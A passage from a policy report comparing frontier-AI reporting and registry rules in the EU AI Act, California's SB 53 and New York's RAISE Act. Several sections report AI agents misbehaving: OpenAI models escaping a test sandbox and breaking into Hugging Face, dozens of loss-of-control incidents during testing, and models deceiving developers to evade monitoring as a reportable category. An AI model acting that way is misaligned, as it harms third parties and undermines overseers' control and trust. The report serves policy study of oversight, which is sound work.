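| Durability | A president can revoke the order | Depends on agreements with individual companies | Depends on a temporary task force |

The trigger creates the main difficulty for a registry, because an international office cannot copy a threshold that the NSA keeps secret. The office could copy a threshold of 10^26 FLOP into its own rules, and a developer anywhere could check whether a planned run exceeds it. But the NSA could not simply supply a FLOP figure instead, because a model's hacking ability also depends on its training data, the tools it can use and how long it may work on a problem. For example, the NSA might designate a model trained with 5 × 10^25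 FLOP and then given intensive practice at breaking into computers, but pass over a general-purpose model trained with four times as much compute.

Officials could instead send the registry only the names of designated models. But a foreign government could then run its own cyber tests on those models and estimate where the threshold lies, so the NSA might refuse to release even the names. A model's absence from the list would also be hard to interpret, because the NSA might have found the model below the threshold or the developer might never have submitted it.

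The threshold may also change. Under the order, officials must "develop and maintain" the benchmark, presumably to keep it up to date with the frontier, according to the law firm Cooley. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this classified process with the public criteria of the EU AI Act. Two designations made a year apart might therefore reflect different standards, so a registry would need at least the date of each one.

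To get around part of the problem, De Mooy proposed that officials publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know when to expect a review, and keep the detailed assessments classified. US export-control rules have long worked this way, with simple published limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, and classified government assessments. A registry could adopt the public screen and leave the classified result blank. If the screen measured only compute, the registry would still miss a small model with exceptional hacking skills, but it would have a rule that other countries could apply.

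Even with a public screen, it would be unclear whether the NSA may share what it learns. The June order promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and the administration had for a time asked companies to withhold unreleased models even from Britain, a close ally.

The voluntary scheme may not last. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, though the White House may extend its work or move it elsewhere. Several bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, could write federal oversight into law. None of the proposals for mandatory requirements had become law by late November, according to PYMNTS's summary of Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

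## European Union: notification of models with systemic risk

The EU's notification duty resembles the reporting that BIS proposed in 2024, but the EU's duty is in force. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, which binds all 27 member states, has required companies to notify the European Commission of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Articles 51 and 52). Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, but it does not appear to have done so.

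### Which models count as a systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider may be based anywhere, but one outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 51 places a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

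Because officials cannot easily measure which models are the most advanced, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change this figure. For now, only this threshold and a related one for companies that heavily modify an existing model trigger a notification, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If a developer matched the frontier with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would belong in the systemic-risk category, but the developer would not have to report it, so the Commission would have to discover it by other means.

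### From notification to reassessment

*Article 52*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

The provider may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. To show that the model is not among the most advanced, the provider should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and the training data. A provider that contests the classification may therefore disclose far more than one that accepts it.

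The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category, because it regards them as a way of managing a systemic risk rather than proof that none exists. But it does accept that the standard for "most advanced" rises over time, and it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today may have a good case that its model doesn't belong in the category, since leading developers now use much more.

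Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification. If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission may designate the model and fine the provider. For other models, it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law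 firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### How early the Commission learns of a training run

Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. Providers can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission concludes in its guidelines that providers should estimate the total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period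 begins.

Suppose a company finishes planning a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and starts training on 5 March. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, when the run may be ten days old. If it had finished planning in January, the notification would have been due before training began.

A second company might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and have nothing to report. But it must keep track of its computing use, and if it decides in June to do more training that will bring its total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks from that decision to report it.

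The duty therefore gives notice near the start of a large run but does not guarantee notice before it. The BIS proposal would normally have produced two notices before a run began. The difference may matter little for a run that lasts months, because the Commission could still ask questions during most of the training period. It matters more if an international body wants to inspect a data centre or object before training starts.

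The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 52 refers to a provider knowing that its model "will" meet the threshold, whereas the Commission wants notice when the provider can foresee that this is reasonably likely. A company with uncertain plans might prefer the narrower reading and wait to notify.

The notification duty's connection to the EU market leaves a larger gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. When the duty took effect, the Commission asked companies to notify it if they had trained, were training or were planning a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A company that had not decided whether to release a model in Europe could argue that it had nothing to report yet.

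Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service the company provides to others. But an American laboratory that used a model only to speed up its own research would probably fall outside the notification duty, an exception that the BIS proposal did not include.

Older models are also missing for now. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, so OpenAI may not yet have had to notify the Commission of GPT-4.

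### What a notification contains

The required notification is short. The European Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the estimated training compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- the method behind the estimate, including any approximations

The first item is more useful to a registry than the bare confirmation that BIS might have received, but the guidelines do not list the model's name, training dates, data centre or any test results. The words "in particular" allow for other items, and the Commission may ask for them in practice.

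Providers notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They submit notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform that protects the confidentiality of documents and confirms who sent them, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An earlier version of the page gave a dedicated email address instead. Providers now also use EU SEND for incident reports, requests for reassessment and the safety documents described below.

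One notification may cover several products sold under different names, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later versions with further training. An international registry with a separate record for each version would therefore need to get the names from other documents.

### Technical documentation and the Code of Practice

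Every provider of a model with systemic risk must keep technical documentation up to date. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the architecture, number of parameters, release date, training process, compute used and evaluation results. The provider has to submit this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

The AI Office receives further documents under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show compliance with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The table lists the main documents that signatories send under the safety and security chapter.

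| Document | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models | Complete within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of completion |
| Model Report | A description of one model, its risk assessment and the reasons for releasing it | By release; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
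| First incident report | What happened and how the model was involved | Two to 15 days after the company learns of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Later incident reports | Progress and the final analysis | Every four weeks while the incident continues; final report within 60 days of its resolution |

The framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The framework's description could help an official find the right department, but it need not name a person who will answer questions from abroad.

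The Model Report supplies most of the risk information missing from the notification, but the company can deliver it on the day of release. Until then, officials may know a model's size and the company's general safety policy but not the model's test results. A registry that copied the EU's documents would receive information about a model's dangers much later than information about its compute.

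A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Their reports may be as detailed as those of signatories but need not follow the Code's structure, so they would be harder to enter in a common list.

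### Incident reports and the Hugging Face case

Article 55 itself requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", so the duty does not depend on the Code. The Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

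On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a standard form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company that expects a fine after every report has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

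The first prominent case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

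Both accounts could be true if the blog post came first, or if Benifei did not know about a confidential notification. Either way, a member of parliament who had worked on the law apparently could not tell whether the reporting system had functioned. Officials in other countries would be even less able to tell unless the Commission shared the report with them.

### The unpublished list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The list is EU law's closest equivalent to a public registry of frontier models, but the Article does not specify what each entry must contain or when the first version is due.

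By early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect, there was no sign of a published list. The Commission has not explained the delay. Confidentiality would be a good reason to omit a model still in training, whose existence may be a commercial secret, but not to omit models that anyone in Europe can buy access to. The Commission may still be deciding disputed cases, or may not want to publish an incomplete list before older models have to comply.

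There is no public count of notifications either. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission confirms that the AI Office has received information and held technical discussions with providers since August 2025. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

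The figure of ten roughly indicates how many developers the Commission considers relevant, not how many have notified it. One company may have notified several models, and the AI Office could have identified another company from that company's public announcements. If most of the ten have filed, the Commission may hold the broadest collection of official frontier-model records outside China, because they would cover American, European and Chinese developers.

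### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could designate models and decide disputes over classification, but it could not punish anyone. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $10,000 for ignoring a BIS survey.

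The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm dealt with the AI Office on behalf of providers, so his date is probably more reliable.

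One group of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while Virkkunen said about 20 companies received those and about ten received the safety questions. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports more than 30 recipients in total, which roughly agrees with her figures.

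The Commission's requests for information could help fill gaps in a registry record. It may demand any information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model's physical infrastructure. Officials could therefore justify asking which data centres hold a model, but would find it harder to justify a question meant only to complete an international list.

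In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There are no reports so far that it has fined a provider of a general-purpose model, designated a model or ordered a recall. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so the lack of fines does not show that companies are complying or that the Commission is unwilling to act.

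Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office needs few people to receive ten or twenty notifications a year, but many more to check whether the compute estimates are right or to find a model that nobody reported.

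### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the notification procedure. The official text of Article 52 showed no amendment as of 27 July 2026. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

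Neither change concerns the duties of frontier-model providers. Before the Omnibus passed, Lawfare also concluded that the proposed delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) confirms that those powers took effect on schedule.

### Applying the six tests

The notification trigger is public and numerical, so an international registry could adopt it directly. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. It mainly omits models that companies keep for internal research or withhold from Europe.

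The EU's timing is better than that of any US scheme now in force. A notification should arrive around the start of training, the risk assessment at release, and incident reports within days of an incident. If an international body received these documents, it could use them to follow a model through most of its life.

A single office receives filings for the whole EU, so a registry would not have to negotiate with 27 national regulators. The Commission's president signed the leaders' September 2026 call for shared incident reporting, which suggests some political willingness to cooperate.

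The information available to an international registry depends on which documents the Commission would share. The notification alone identifies the developer and gives the training compute and the method used to count it. The technical documentation and Model Report would add the model's name, release date and test results, and the company or its EU representative could serve as the contact. Location is the clearest gap, because neither the notification nor Annex XI specifically requires it. The start and end dates of training may also be missing.

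Whether the Commission may share the filings is much less certain. It could send a published list to anyone, but Article 78 of the Act requires it to protect the confidential information in the filings.

The duty is more durable than the US schemes because no single official can revoke it. Ending it would require the Commission to propose an amendment and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree. This process can still be quick. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it was law by the following July.

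## California: SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. But it does not require a developer to tell the state that it has begun a training run or that a model exists. Developers publish most of what the law requires on their own websites, while the state receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks of using models internally.

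### A narrower bill than its predecessor

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. He then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

Legislators narrowed the new bill further to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. They also let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of their public documents and give the state confidential summaries instead. The narrower definition of an incident became controversial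 within seven months of the law taking effect, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### What each class of developer owes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold. Both the original run and later fine-tuning count toward that threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run, before it finishes or releases the model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

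| Document | Who owes it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Company website | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Company website | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Risk-assessment summaries within that report | Large developers | Company website | Same as above |
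| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |

The framework explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk, but a large developer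 must follow the framework it publishes.

A transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The system card that many developers already publish with a new model can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

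Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing could train a model above the threshold without having to send the state any summaries of internal risk. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not face the fine of up to $1 million per violation, which applies only to large developers.

### What the state does not learn

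A large developer might start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in January, finish it in May, use the model for its own research from June and release it in October. Under the BIS proposal, officials would normally have known of the run before January. If the company meant to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission would expect to hear of the run by about January.

In California the company files nothing in January or May. The first document the state receives that might mention the model is a summary of internal-use risks, some time after June. The company sends this summary only if it has assessed those risks, and the statute does not require it to name the models covered. In October the company publishes a transparency report but does not have to send the state a copy. Letting an outside laboratory test the model over the summer would not have changed the timetable, because access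 given mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

If the same developer were below the revenue line, the state might never receive anything about the model.

Officials would find it hard to build their own list from company websites, because a transparency report does not have to give the model's training compute, or even confirm that it is above 10^26. Developers also publish system cards for smaller models, so a reader could not always tell which ones the law required. Missing reports would be even harder to find, since nobody has to tell the state that there is a model to report on.

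*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. These employees could reveal a model unknown to the state, but a registry cannot depend on someone taking the risk of reporting.

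### Incidents and internal-use summaries

The Office of Emergency Services (OES) coordinates California's response to disasters. Its cybersecurity centre hosts a secure portal for both kinds of filing, which OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also use the portal to report incidents.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
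- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

A developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be OES, so the most urgent warning may first reach an agency with no other records about the model.

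The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which may come late. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped a test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A shorter deadline would not have helped during those days.

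The reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute does not require the form to ask for the model's name or version. Most developers would presumably give the name in the description, but an international office trying to match incidents to models would want a separate field for it.

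Large developers must submit the internal-use summaries every three months by default, but they can choose another reasonable schedule if they inform OES in writing. The statute does not require OES to approve the schedule, so two companies might report on similar models at quite different intervals. OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

From 1 January 2027, OES must report annually to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as CalMatters pointed out before the law took effect. A foreign official could use it to see whether incidents were becoming more common, but not to update a record on a particular model.

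### Letting a federal rule stand in for the state's

SB 53 has an equivalence clause, which would let a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead of California's. It works as follows:

1. OES identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to provide for reports to California.
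2. OES may then adopt a regulation designating the document.
3. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard declares its intention to OES.
4. To the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, it also complies with California's incident-reporting section. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

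Under the fourth step, nonbinding federal guidance could become enforceable in California against a large developer that had chosen to follow it. But the clause covers only the section on incident reporting, so the developer would still have to send OES its summaries of internal risk and publish its framework and transparency reports.

OES does not appear to have designated any federal document so far. The White House task force's October demand for incident reports would be a poor candidate, because it was too vague for OES to compare with California's rules.

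The clause does not extend to foreign or international rules. A developer that reports an incident to the EU's AI Office must also report it to OES if it meets California's definition, and OES could not accept a filing with an international registry as a substitute. Elsewhere in the law, international standards matter only because companies must address them in their frameworks and the state's Department of Technology must consider them when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

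SB 53 could accommodate an international reporting format indirectly. If a federal agency adopted such a format in its own guidance, OES could designate that guidance, and developers could then use one format for both governments. California might lose information, however, because the federal guidance need not require anyone to send the state copies of reports.

### The first year

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation was made in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards on models with "high" cybersecurity risk, a category in which it had placed this model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only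 if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy.

The Midas Project seems right that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Publication allowed an outside group to compare OpenAI's promise with its safety report, which would not have been possible for a model that OpenAI kept for internal use. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have sought a fine under SB 53 since then.

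KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack was not known to have killed or injured anyone, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, which that exclusion does not cover, although KQED reported that it expressly does. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable without either condition.

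Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that more work remained. By September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to verify companies' frameworks independently, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

That month he also signed two related bills, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. California does not yet have a registry of AI models. Neither bill appears to have changed SB 53's filing duties.

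On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had worked constructively with the state.

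Bonta's office had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The figure of 80 therefore came from investigators' questions, and nothing indicates that OpenAI had reported these incidents through the portal. Many were probably not reportable, because SB 53 does not require developers to count escapes, or to report an escape that harmed nobody unless it involved the kind of deception in the fourth category. A short list of incident reports in a registry would therefore not be good evidence that little has gone wrong.

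The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions instead of SB 53's penalty clause. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. However, the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

OES does not appear to have disclosed how many incident reports or internal-use summaries it received in 2026. The annual report may provide the first figures on incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists unsettled practical questions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information by urgency. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national model registry,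 also co-wrote this report.

### The November proposals

Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered. They would shorten the incident deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, widen the range of reportable incidents, and make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and the Legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

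Hadfield, the lead author of the 2023 registry proposal, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. The main recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) do not include a registry of models, but the governor's office does propose independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio adds that state officials might assign the auditors, to keep companies from choosing friendly ones. Officials would probably need to know about a training run to assign an auditor to it, so this proposal might create a notification duty even if no bill called it one.

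### Using California's records abroad

SB 53's public disclosures are currently more useful to a registry than its confidential submissions. An international office could copy the transparency reports without permission. The reports would include the developer's name, in practice the model's name, the release date, a contact channel and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. They need not include the training compute, training dates or data centre location. Since reports are due only at release, the registry would also receive them months later than an EU notification.

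The confidential filings would mainly add information about incidents and internal use. OES is a public authority with a working portal, but it handles emergencies in one US state and has no obvious foreign counterpart for AI. The filings it receives are exempt from public-records requests, and the statute's list of permitted recipients includes the federal government but no foreign government.

SB 53 is fairly secure within California, because repealing it would take a vote of the Legislature and the next governor could not revoke it by order. Congress could still preempt it.

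## New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois modelled their frontier-AI laws on California's SB 53, and South Korea uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike California, New York will keep a public list of large developers. The list is the closest any US law comes to a registry of frontier AI, but it covers companies rather than models.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

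New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

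The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it. The table compares the new article with SB 53 and with the version signed in December, as summarized in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

| Point | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Above 10^26 operations | Same as amended RAISE |
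| Distilled model | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Same as amended RAISE |
| Harm to people | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Before release | Test for "unreasonable risk" | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
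| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Suppose a developer used a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the computing for the smaller model cost $6 million. The original Act would have covered both models, but the amended one apparently covers only the larger. A registry that relied on the amended definition could miss small models that perform almost as well as frontier models.

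The amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident. The original list included the escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model and a critical failure of technical controls, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. These events counted only if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face might have qualified. New York now uses California's four categories, so a developer would probably not have to report such an attack there either.

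The amended law is broader in other respects. Developers below the revenue threshold must now report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, and large developers must register and send summaries of their internal-use risks to the state.

### Registering with New York

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the law. Hochul announced in September that registration would begin in November, and the portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

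From that date, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of DIGIT's costs. The statement gives:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- for a privately held company, anyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years; for a publicly traded one, only owners of 50% or more
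- a first, second and third contact, responsible for receiving questions from DIGIT "or other governmental entities"

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a model or the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts.

New York's ban on operating without registration resembles the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and her co-authors, except that the state does not forbid customers to use an unregistered company's models. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million for each later failure.

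DIGIT could probably turn its list of companies into a list of models without a new law. The Act lets DIGIT prescribe the form of the statement and consider additional reporting requirements, and it requires companies to supply "all the information required by the office". That broad wording seems to favour DIGIT, although a company might object that the Act's own list covers only corporate details. The office may not be ready to do this soon, since it announced its first full-time hire only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

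### One developer with three models

The table shows what New York and the European Commission would have on file about a hypothetical private American company with $2 billion in revenue, customers in New York and Europe, and three separately trained models.

| Model | New York | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^26 operations, on sale in both places | Nothing specific to the model in the company's statement | A notification with its training compute |
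| B: 4 × 10^25 operations, on sale in both places | Nothing | A notification with its training compute |
| C: 2 × 10^26 operations, only for the company's own research | Possibly a risk summary, which need not name the model | Probably nothing |

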